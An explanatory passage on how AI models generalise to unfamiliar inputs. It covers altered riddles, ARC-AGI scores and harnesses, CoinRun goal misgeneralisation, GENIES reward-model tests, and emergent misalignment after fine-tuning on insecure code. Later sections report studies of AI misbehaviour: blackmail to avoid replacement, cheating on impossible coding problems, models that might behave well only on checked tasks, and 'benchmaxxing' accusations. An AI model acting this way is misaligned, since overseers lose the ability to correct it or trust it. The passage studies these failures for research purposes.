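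Rao and colleagues suggest that uncertainty builds up over long chains and the model falls back on "False". That doesn't fit Claude's score of at least 97.5% on chains of eight to ten steps. They also call the failure structural because its rate stayed about the same at every temperature. But when they reran the 31 problems at temperature zero, only 46% failed in the same way, so chance evidently affects which problems fail. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that checks only final answers would record these cases as failures of logic. It might also count cut-off answers as failures. On the invented operators, a limit of 256 tokens cut off so many answers that accuracy appeared to fall by 30 to 54 points.

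### Riddles with the trick removed

Variants are most revealing when a remembered answer would be wrong. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

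They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times on each of the 60 items. They also tested 100 people, who each answered three riddles of each kind.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Every model did significantly worse on the altered riddles than on the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and the best overall score, 91%. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models supplied a trick that the question didn't need.

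Fascendini and colleagues' study has direct evidence of memorisation, which the GSM-Symbolic study lacks. They gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and those that recalled more also solved more. Stronger memorisation of a riddle was associated with higher accuracy on that riddle and lower accuracy on its altered version. Harder wording or larger numbers could lower scores on the altered versions, but they wouldn't produce these opposite associations with memorisation.

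The result applies to quick answers, since no model ran in its reasoning mode and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. GPT-4o gave short answers to the two-step chains, which is a reason to expect better scores with more room to reason.

The comparison with people is also uneven. Fascendini and colleagues excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, but the models had probably been trained on the answers to the genuine riddles. The altered riddles allow a fairer comparison, although each person saw both kinds in one sitting and could notice that some had no trick, whereas the models were given each item separately.

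## ARC: grid puzzles with a new rule in every task

Renamed word problems and altered riddles still require kinds of reasoning that a model has practised many times. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), introduced in 2019, to give every task a new rule. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the second grid in each pair is a transformed version of the first. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to another grid. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected grid exactly.

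### One small task

Suppose every grid is black apart from one or two coloured cells, and the task shows these three pairs.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 (3 × 3) | A red cell in the top left corner | The top row is red |
| Pair 2 (3 × 3) | A blue cell in the centre | The middle column is blue |
| Pair 3 (3 × 3) | A red cell in the centre and a blue cell in the top right corner | The middle row is red and the right column is blue, but the cell where they cross is red |
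| Test (5 × 5) | A red cell in row 4, column 2, and a blue cell in row 1, column 5 | ? |

Pairs 1 and 2 fit at least two rules. The direction of each line might depend on the coloured cell's colour, with red filling its row and blue its column, or on its position, with corner cells filling rows and central cells filling columns. Pair 3 rules out the position rule, because its central cell fills a row. It also shows that the cell where the two lines cross is red. In the correct answer, row 4 is red, the rest of column 5 is blue, and the other 16 cells stay black.

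A solver can check a proposed rule against the example pairs before answering. Many of the strongest systems of 2025 did this in a loop, revising the rule between checks.

Each task has a different rule, but its example pairs are part of the input, so the instruction is always to do what the examples show. Developers can therefore train a model on thousands of invented grid tasks, much as Lake and Baroni did with miniature languages. How new a hidden ARC task is to that model then depends on how much the puzzle writers' ideas differ from the developers'.

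### From 3% to 95%, and then games

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation maintains the test, which now has three versions, called ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3. The first two consist of grid tasks like the one above, with harder rules in the second. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games on a grid, without instructions. The player has to act to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win.

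The July 2026 scores in the table come from *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the 62.7% comes from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, both by ARC Prize.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | – | 3.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | – | 37.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | – | – | 0.50% (as rescored in April) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
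| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 95.0% (OpenAI's figure) | 62.7% |

The cost of scoring 75% on ARC-AGI-1 also fell, from about $200 per task with OpenAI's o3-preview to $0.49 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post.

OpenAI reported the 95.0% score itself. ARC Prize warns that self-reported scores are often based on different data and prompts from its verified scores, so the gap between 90.4% and 95.0% means little.

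ARC Prize also runs a contest in which systems must work within a limited computing budget. The 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks at $0.20 per task, while the best verified system overall, a refinement loop built on Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% on the set used for commercial models (ARC Prize, 2025). ARC Prize announced the 2026 contest results on 4 December 2026. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (Gerer, 2026), a press release for the winning team, reports that the team scored 91.25% offline with open-source AI and that four teams passed the contest's 85% target. If an offline contest entry can reach 91%, a high score on ARC-AGI-2 no longer requires one of the largest commercial models, and it is doubtful how well the score measures general ability.

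### How much the harness matters

An ARC-AGI-3 game can last hundreds of moves, so a model needs a record of what it has already tried. Software called a harness keeps this record, shows the model the game and passes the model's moves to the game.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders argued that this interface had lowered the score of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves with brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of dropping it (compaction). On the public games, the score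 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize replied that the fair way to compare models is a standardised set-up without provider-specific settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results both with and without such settings. Its second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own methods for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores on non-public games at six settings for how much the model reasons.

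| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a great deal with the standard harness, where Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its reasoning in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. If "none" really means no private reasoning, preserving that reasoning can't explain the adapter's 61-point advantage in the last row, and most of the advantage must come from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation.

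Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that with the same harness Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. A change of harness can't explain that 55-point difference. Memory alone didn't bring Sol close to Astra either. With its reasoning kept and its history summarised, Sol reached only 38.3%, on public games that it found easier than the hidden ones.

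A harness can also contain much of the solution. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a "Human Intelligence Harness", which ARC Prize built with as much human knowledge as possible. It scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026, when the best model on the standard harness was at 0.50%. Another listed harness, which gave a model memory and the ability to run code, scored 5.2%. The Provider Adapter is much more like a memory aid than a set of answers. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as inaccessible to rival developers, whereas The Next Web notes that it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both can be true, because anyone can use these features with OpenAI's models, but a rival can't apply them to its own models.

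### Better generalisation or more practice?

ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model has artificial general intelligence. It defines that as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed mechanics and a definite goal, unlike most problems outside a test.

The strongest evidence is how few actions Astra used. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. A program that tried everything would use far more. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

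Every game is solvable by people, but not everyone solves every game, so the human baseline is lower than it may seem. Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. Most testers were presumably new to games of this kind, but we don't know whether Astra was. We would expect efficient play from a model that infers rules well, but also from one that has practised on many similar games.

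There is some evidence of such practice on the earlier versions. ARC's files represent colours by digits, and *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's review of that year, notes that models used the right colour for each digit without being told the code. This suggests that the models had trained on ARC data, although knowing the code doesn't solve a task. ARC Prize maintains that nobody can memorise the ARC-AGI-3 games because the test set is hidden. Hiding the test set makes it unlikely that models have trained on the exact games, but developers can still build similar games and train models on those.

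Anthropic has not explained Claude Opus 5's jump to 30%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* lists targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes, and reports smaller gains on independent tests of other abilities. Similarly, The Next Web reports that Astra at launch only matched its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index of many tests. Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder tasks soon afterwards, so the tie may partly reflect the older, easier tasks.

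Two other critics, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, quoted by The Next Web, accuse OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or repeating evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. They were discussing the company's launch figures in general, several of which changed after publication. The objection is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran the tests and published all 12 results, and even the adapter's worst score was 96.7%.

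The harness therefore accounts for the last 37 points of Astra's score, but not for the rise to 62.7%. It is harder to tell whether that rise came from better generalisation or from training on similar tasks, and both probably contributed. Astra must have inferred rules that it was not given, since the hidden games differ from the public ones. It would be much easier to judge how far its ability extends beyond games of this type if OpenAI disclosed what the model was trained on.

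### The right pictures from the wrong features

With a small network, researchers can control all the training data and examine how the network gets its answers. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, did both with pictures modelled on ARC grids. Each picture is 32 × 32 pixels and shows one red or blue object on a black canvas. The network receives the picture and a 0 or 1 specifying which of two actions to perform, and must produce the resulting picture. In the Translate dataset, the actions move the object five pixels in one of two directions. In the Rotate dataset, they turn it by 90 or 180 degrees. The network doesn't have to infer a rule from examples, as it would in ARC, so only the combinations of shape, colour and action are new.

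Each of these three features has two values, which makes eight combinations. If the shapes are squares and crosses, the training set could contain red squares moving left, plus the three combinations that differ from this in one feature: blue squares moving left, red crosses moving left and red squares moving up. A blue square moving up is at distance 1, because changing one feature turns it into a training combination. A blue cross moving up is at distance 2. Size and position vary at random throughout.

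Dimitriadis and Samothrakis trained three standard designs and two of their own, ten times each. All five did well on new pictures of familiar combinations. The table shows the share of pictures they got completely right on the new combinations in Translate.

| Network | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row-and-column copier (their design) | 100% | 100% |
| Pixel copier (their design) | about 80% | slightly lower |
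| Transformer | about 40% | 0% |
| Convolutional network (a standard design for images) | 10% or less | 0% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a plain layered network) | 10% or less | 0% |

The standard networks made different kinds of errors. At distance 1, the convolutional network usually drew the right object but moved it the wrong way, using the action it had seen with such objects in training. The Transformer performed the right action but got a few pixels wrong.

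Judged by accuracy alone, the row-and-column copier had solved Translate. Both purpose-built networks choose an input pixel to copy for each output pixel, so it was possible to check how the copier did it. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis coloured each input pixel by its position and gave each output pixel the colour of its source, which showed where the copied pixels came from. If the network had learned to treat the object as a unit, the object's pixels would have moved together, separately from the background. Instead, whole rows and columns moved, whether or not they contained part of the object.

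This works for Translate because the background is plain black, so moving a blue square to the left looks the same as moving the columns that contain it. The network also didn't have to discover the preference for rows and columns, because the researchers had built it in. A quarter turn makes rows into columns, and the same design failed to generalise on Rotate, although both purpose-built networks got some pictures right at distance 1. The other copier, which lacked the built-in preference, also moved large patches of pixels that didn't correspond to objects.

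Whether these features are wrong depends on what the network is supposed to learn. Moving rows and columns gives the correct answer to every Translate picture in the test, and nothing in training favours objects over rows, so the test is unfair in Geiger and colleagues' sense. A picture with two objects side by side, only one of which should move, would distinguish the two rules by accuracy alone. The failure on Rotate shows the limits of the design, not what happens when a network trained on Translate is given a new task, because the networks that failed were trained on Rotate from the start.

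The experiment is small, with main networks of between four and six million parameters. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis could not tune them properly because accuracy on familiar combinations was already at its ceiling, as on COGS. But one clear case is enough to show that a network can reach perfect accuracy on a carefully defined shift using a rule that does not represent objects. They therefore recommend testing a network on a wide variety of shifts and examining its internal features. They suspect that Lake and Baroni's network also learned the distribution of its training tasks rather than reusable parts, though they did not examine it.

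Nobody outside OpenAI can make such a map for GPT-6 Astra, and even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. The notes Astra wrote while playing are a partial substitute. They record objects, positions and planned operations in shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 identify coloured mechanisms in the game. These notes are evidence that Astra tracked the parts of the game that matter, which the row-and-column copier did not do. They are weaker evidence than the pixel maps, which show exactly what the network copied, because they may leave out much of what determined Astra's moves.

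## CoinRun, GENIES and later tests: how behaviour generalises

Most of the tests so far check whether a model gives the right answer. A system that acts can also fail by moving skilfully through a new situation but reaching the wrong outcome. Researchers then say that it pursues the wrong goal, meaning that it keeps arriving at the same kind of outcome from many starting points. The phrase describes the system's behaviour and implies nothing about what the system wants.

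### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test agents (programs that choose actions) on levels they had not trained on. The character starts at the far left, has to get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin. A program generates the levels and always puts the coin at the far right.

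In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a neural-network agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin's position was fixed. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

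Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random. The random program often succeeded because the coin is often on the way. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind the agent.

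Armstrong and colleagues think the extra 3.63 points plausibly come from the agent's skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues made a better comparison here. They calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it treated the coin as invisible, and their trained agent missed it less often, so the coin probably had some influence on its path.

### Lost skill or a different goal

An agent that headed for every coin but died on the way 41% of the time would also score 59%. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted capability failures, where the agent dies or gets stuck, separately from goal misgeneralisation, where it reaches the end of the level without the coin. More skill would fix the first problem but could make the second worse, because a capable agent can do more damage pursuing the wrong goal.

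They also proposed a formal way to distinguish the two, which compares how probable an agent's path is under two hypotheses. The first is that the agent is heading for some goal, with the probability averaged over all possible goals. The second is that it reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. If the path is more probable under the first hypothesis but the reward is still low, the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

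They checked this definition on a 20 × 20 grid with paths they had constructed themselves. A path to the goal's old position and a path to its new position each had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start had a probability of 0.07. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

It can be hard to say what an agent's goal is, even when it clearly has one. "Go right" and "go to the wall at the end" both fit the CoinRun results. Langosco and colleagues tested which fits better by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "go right". But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The critic and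 the part of the network that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

Another of their games shows that the substitute doesn't have to match the reward exactly in training. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

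### How much evidence settles the goal

When the coin is always at the right during training, an agent can succeed by learning either "get the coin" or "go right". The test is unfair by Geiger and colleagues' standard because the training levels give the agent no basis for choosing the coin. CoinRun is therefore a good test of which goal a network learns when the training data allow both, not of whether it can learn the intended one.

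A little extra evidence in training may be enough for an agent to learn the intended goal. The CoinRun agent did much better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Results were less encouraging in a maze experiment, where the target was a piece of cheese that was originally always in the top right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

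Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why an agent can learn the wrong goal even when a few training mazes distinguish it from the right one. Suppose each maze is worth at most 1 point and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 points of the best possible average, it may produce this agent. In general, an agent can end up with the wrong goal if the share of mazes that distinguish the goals is no larger than the shortfall in average score that training tolerates.

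They propose repeatedly training the agent on the mazes where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. For an agent that ignores the cheese, those are the mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where it may lose almost the whole point each time. They proved that an idealised version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation. In experiments, existing versions were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes failed. The method also requires that developers can train on the situations that matter and reward the right behaviour in them.

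Armstrong and colleagues got the missing information from a person instead. Their program compared the training levels with unlabelled images from 50 levels where the coin had moved, and produced two candidate goals. After a person picked the right one, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels. An agent that pursued both goals, with no person choosing between them, got it in 65.42%. The algorithm belongs to Armstrong's company, and the article doesn't explain how it works, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

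### Which substitute an agent learns

In a maze variant, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in a much larger study. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in small mazes, using 12 combinations of shape and colour. Some agents trained on one object, and others on one object and then another. Each agent then chose between two objects in 100 mazes for each of 276 pairings. Shape usually mattered more than colour, though crosses had an especially strong effect and black an especially weak one. The gem result may therefore depend on the particular line, gem and colours used.

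Brown and Young also tested whether the choices were coherent, meaning that a single score for each object could predict them. If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A over B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. Training had not required this consistency, since the agents had only ever had one object to reach.

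The order of training also mattered. Agents trained on one object and then another still favoured features of the first, even when the second lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents favoured it more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features. Knowing an agent's final task is therefore not enough to predict what it will do elsewhere.

### GENIES: what does a reward model reward?

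Language models are often trained partly on scores from a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. People can give the reward model examples only for answers they can judge, so developers have to hope that its scores remain sensible on harder questions. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts in eight categories to test whether they do.

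Each shift pairs a source dataset, used for training, with a target dataset, used for testing. Each example in these datasets has an instruction and two responses, one clearly better than the other. In many of the datasets, ChatGPT wrote some or all of the text, including worse responses that were meant to look plausible. The reward model scores both responses and should score the better one higher, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

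| Category | Example of a source | Example of a target |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Python programming | US history |
| Response quality | Poor code against even worse code | Better code against worse code |
| Difficulty | Easy visual puzzles | Hard visual puzzles |
| Similarity to pretraining text | Ordinary Python | Python with altered syntax |
| Encoding | General instructions and exam questions | Answers in Spanish |
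| Context | Maths questions | Maths by a fictional character |
| Unwanted personas | General instructions and exam questions | Instructions with a reward for disobeying |
| Spurious cues | The better response is always shorter | The better response is always longer |

The first six categories are meant only to be large changes. The last two test whether a model has learned particular wrong rules, much as moving the coin does in CoinRun. In a simplified example from the personas category, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. A model that scores obedience should give the lower-case answer a higher score.

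Clymer and colleagues wanted to separate bad generalisation from lack of ability. Let S be a model's accuracy on the target after training on the source. T is an estimate of what the model is capable of, which they got by training it on examples of the target task itself, with any misleading cue removed. Z is the accuracy of an untrained baseline that picks whichever response the pretrained model finds more probable. Their two main measures are

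elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

The first formula estimates how much of its ability the model shows on the target, and the second estimates how much of that is due to training on the source. The table shows the results of both formulas for Meta's LLaMA-30B, calculated from published data.

| Source | Target | S | Z | T | Elicitation | Differential elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
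| Python code | Truthful answers | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Python code | Wrong answers, when the instruction asks for them | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Maths | Obeying despite an offered reward | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% | 0.50 | −0.03 |
| Visual puzzles | Questions that tempt people into a mistake | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100.0% | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Visual puzzles | Not pandering to the user | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% | 0.98 | 0.44 |

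The models did well on the large but ordinary shifts. After training on Python code, LLaMA-30B judged 84% of US history examples correctly. But the table shows that this training did not teach it to score whether a response follows the instruction. If it had, the model would have had little trouble with requests for a wrong answer.

### Do reward models prefer a persona?

Clymer and colleagues conclude that the reward models favoured personas, or types of speaker, that resemble internet text, where human-like mistakes, agreeableness and an interest in money are all common. Their main evidence is that the trained model chose the response to which the pretrained model assigned a higher probability on 70% of target examples, but chose the response that followed the instruction on only 66%.

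The cause is less certain. Clymer and colleagues suggest that models more easily pick up features that are common in pretraining text, but they describe their evidence for this as weak. Ability isn't the explanation, because estimated capability was high on most targets and hardly correlated with accuracy. The models might have learned to reward probability itself, since the better response in the source data was usually the more probable one. If so, they should have made more of the baseline's mistakes after training on sources where probability was a better guide, but that correlation was only 0.2.

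The last row of the table is also a reason not to treat the persona as a fixed preference. After training on visual puzzles, the model avoided pandering in 94.4% of cases. When it was trained on general instructions and exam questions instead, the published differential elicitation on the same target was −0.10, which implies an accuracy of about 42%. The model's preference evidently depended on the source data as well as on pretraining.

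As in CoinRun, a few examples sometimes changed the outcome. Replacing about six of the 650 source examples with target examples greatly reduced pandering. But a model trained to prefer short answers kept doing so even when 10% of its examples favoured long ones.

The 15 hardest shifts make up the GENIES benchmark. The best of the seven training methods, Mass Mean Shift, looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good responses from bad ones. Its differential elicitation averaged 12%, compared with 4% for standard fine-tuning and an estimated ceiling of 48%. Part of this modest gain comes from a quirk of the measure. On the shift from short to long answers, Mass Mean Shift scored 0.63, but random guessing scored 0.52 because the untrained baseline did so much worse than chance. Mass Mean Shift's accuracy was close to or below chance on six of the 15 shifts.

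### Is it like a wind tunnel?

People can't directly check whether a reward model is accurate on tasks too hard for them to judge, so Clymer and colleagues propose testing it on shifts that people can check. For example, a training method that controls generalisation from easy to hard maths would be more likely to work on still harder tasks.

Engineers can learn about a large wing by testing a small one in a wind tunnel because they know that air flows the same way around both if certain ratios match, such as the air's speed to the speed of sound. Researchers have no comparable theory for reward models, so they have to judge by other means whether a toy distribution shift resembles the real one.

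The toy shift should at least separate the same competing rules as the shift it stands in for. On most maths questions, easy or hard, the correct answer is also the one a well-informed person would approve of, so a model could have learned to give either and still do well on both kinds of question. On a task beyond human ability, the two rules may conflict. Testing whether a model generalises from easy maths to hard maths is therefore like testing a CoinRun agent on new levels with the coin still at the right. The shifts in the last two categories are more useful because they make the rules conflict in cases that people can check.

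The model also has to succeed by a method that would still work in the real case. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgements, which may not work on tasks that no person can judge.

A further difference is that GENIES measures average accuracy on a fixed set of responses, whereas developers may use a reward model to train another model. That second model may learn to produce exactly the responses that the reward model overrates. Clymer and colleagues note that the reward model would then need to perform well even in the worst case.

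The analogy holds better across model sizes than across kinds of task. Over the 69 shifts, the accuracy of a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters correlated at 0.95 with that of the 30-billion version, and the accuracy of a 3-billion model correlated with it at 0.74. A small model can therefore indicate where a larger one will fail, though these sizes span only a factor of ten. Larger models did better on the ordinary shifts, but on average no better on those that test for a particular wrong rule.

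GENIES is therefore better at finding faults than at showing that a model has none. The $100 examples are enough to show that a model isn't reliably scoring obedience. A perfect score on all 69 shifts would exclude only the wrong rules that researchers had thought to test.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Later experiments moved from reward models, which only score text, to how language models themselves behave after training on a narrow kind of data. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models that year on responses containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general prompts unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

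In control experiments, training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational, so learning to write flawed code can't be the whole explanation. The original data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broader one, "behave like an assistant that harms its users". The broader rule fits the educational data less well. Which rule the models learned has to be inferred from their behaviour, as with the CoinRun agent.

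If narrow training can make a model behave worse in general, it might also make one behave better. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a finding by Tice and colleagues that training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems affects the model's own behaviour. The documents included invented news articles, lectures and film plots. OpenAI's researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents in which an AI system chooses the good action and another on 230,000 in which it chooses the bad action. The third skipped this stage, known as midtraining. All three then had the same training in reasoning, without any safety training.

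The effect weakened as the tests became less like the documents. On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations, the version trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found.

On five of seven chat tests, the two versions with extra training got similar scores. On the other two, the version trained on good examples did better on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the version trained on bad examples did better on a set of difficult ethical questions. On tests that required carrying out tasks, including impossible coding problems that can lead models to cheat, the average scores of all three versions did not differ significantly.

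OpenAI suggests that documents about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. Each version was run only once, so chance differences between runs could also explain some of the odd results. The study provides evidence that this set of documents had no large, general benefit, but weaker evidence that midtraining can't work. The researchers point out that more documents, a different kind of document or an earlier start might have had more effect.

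At least two differences between the experiments may explain why insecure code changed behaviour so broadly when stories about AI did not. The insecure code appeared in the model's own responses, whereas the stories described other AI systems. The fine-tuning on code also came last, while the stories were followed by reasoning training, which may have overridden their effect. Brown and Young found that early goals outlasted later training, but their agents had been rewarded for pursuing those goals, not just trained on descriptions of them.

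### A model built to generalise badly

Training can also lower a model's performance on a task it is able to do. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model to show this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. The work also appears under the title *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, where a "model organism" is a simple system that researchers build to study a problem.

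In one experiment, researchers put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each multiple-choice question and trained Google's small Gemma 3 1B model to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly after tag A and refuses after tag B, while Bob does the reverse. After 1,500 examples, the model began about half of its responses as Alice and the rest as Bob.

Suppose the model responds as Alice with probability w, and an attempted answer is right with probability c. Its accuracy is then w · c on questions with tag A and (1 − w) · c on questions with tag B. If w is 0.5 and c is 0.6, both are 30%. Reinforcement learning on tag A rewards only correct answers, which only Alice gives on those questions, so it pushes w towards 1. Accuracy therefore rises towards 60% on tag A and falls towards zero on tag B.

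The results were close to what this calculation predicts. In the main runs, where the model always gave its most probable response, training on tag A raised accuracy on questions with that tag from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on the same questions with tag B fell from 40% to zero. Training on tag B had the opposite effect. The original Gemma model had scored 65.1% on such questions, so training on tag A had mostly restored its earlier performance with that tag without teaching it anything new.

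In another version, the tags were years and the characters refused all questions dated after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training the model on questions from 2025 and then 2026 improved its performance on those years, but its accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. The experiment is meant to show how regular retraining on recent tasks could keep fixing known failures without preventing new ones on later tasks.

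The researchers caused these failures by writing the refusals into the training examples, where no character ever answered a question from 2027. The experiments show that a model's training score can rise while its performance collapses on other inputs, but they don't show that ordinary training produces characters like Alice and Bob.

The construction shows a danger for tests like GENIES. If a model could distinguish tasks that people check from tasks that they don't, training on the checked tasks might improve its behaviour only on those. Barzdukas and colleagues found the same pattern with larger models, with two different question sets in place of the tags, and with characters who differed in the language of their reasoning instead of their names. But they made these changes one at a time and had difficulty combining them in a single, more realistic experiment.

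## Which failures recur, and why

Models that do well on familiar examples can fail on unfamiliar ones in ways that seem to have little in common. An agent may run past a coin, for example, or a network may leave a condition out of a database query. The table sorts such failures by type and gives recent evidence on whether newer models still show them.

| Failure | Testbeds | In newer models |
|---|---|---|
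| Known word in a new role | SCAN, gSCAN, COGS | Rarer after pretraining, but two fine-tuned models that Fu and Liu tested still got 22% and 31% of SCAN's "turn left" commands wrong |
| Greater length | SCAN, formal languages, arithmetic, Tower of Hanoi | Yes. Reasoning models of early 2025 failed on tall towers, and no model that Fu and Liu tested solved as much as a quarter of SCAN's length split |
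| Deeper nesting | COGS, SLOG | Yes in 2023, when T5 and LLaMA scored 0% on clauses nested five or more deep in the middle of a sentence |
| Dropped clause | CFQ | Rarer. Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gets 91% of the first MCD split right, so at most 9% of its answers there can lack a clause |
| Distraction by irrelevant parts | GSM-NoOp, altered riddles | Yes. o1-preview lost 19 points in 2024, and familiar wording misled models of 2026 when they answered quickly |
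| Changed rule | WhyShift, TableShift | Yes. Tabular foundation models still lost performance in July 2026, though that test did not separate changes in the rule from changes in the inputs |
| Right skill, wrong goal | CoinRun, GENIES | Yes in small agents. GPT-4o showed a related effect in 2025 after training on insecure code |

Much of this evidence comes from small models or models more than a year old, so a "yes" doesn't mean that the strongest models of 2026 fail in the same way.

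### Two rules that fit the same examples

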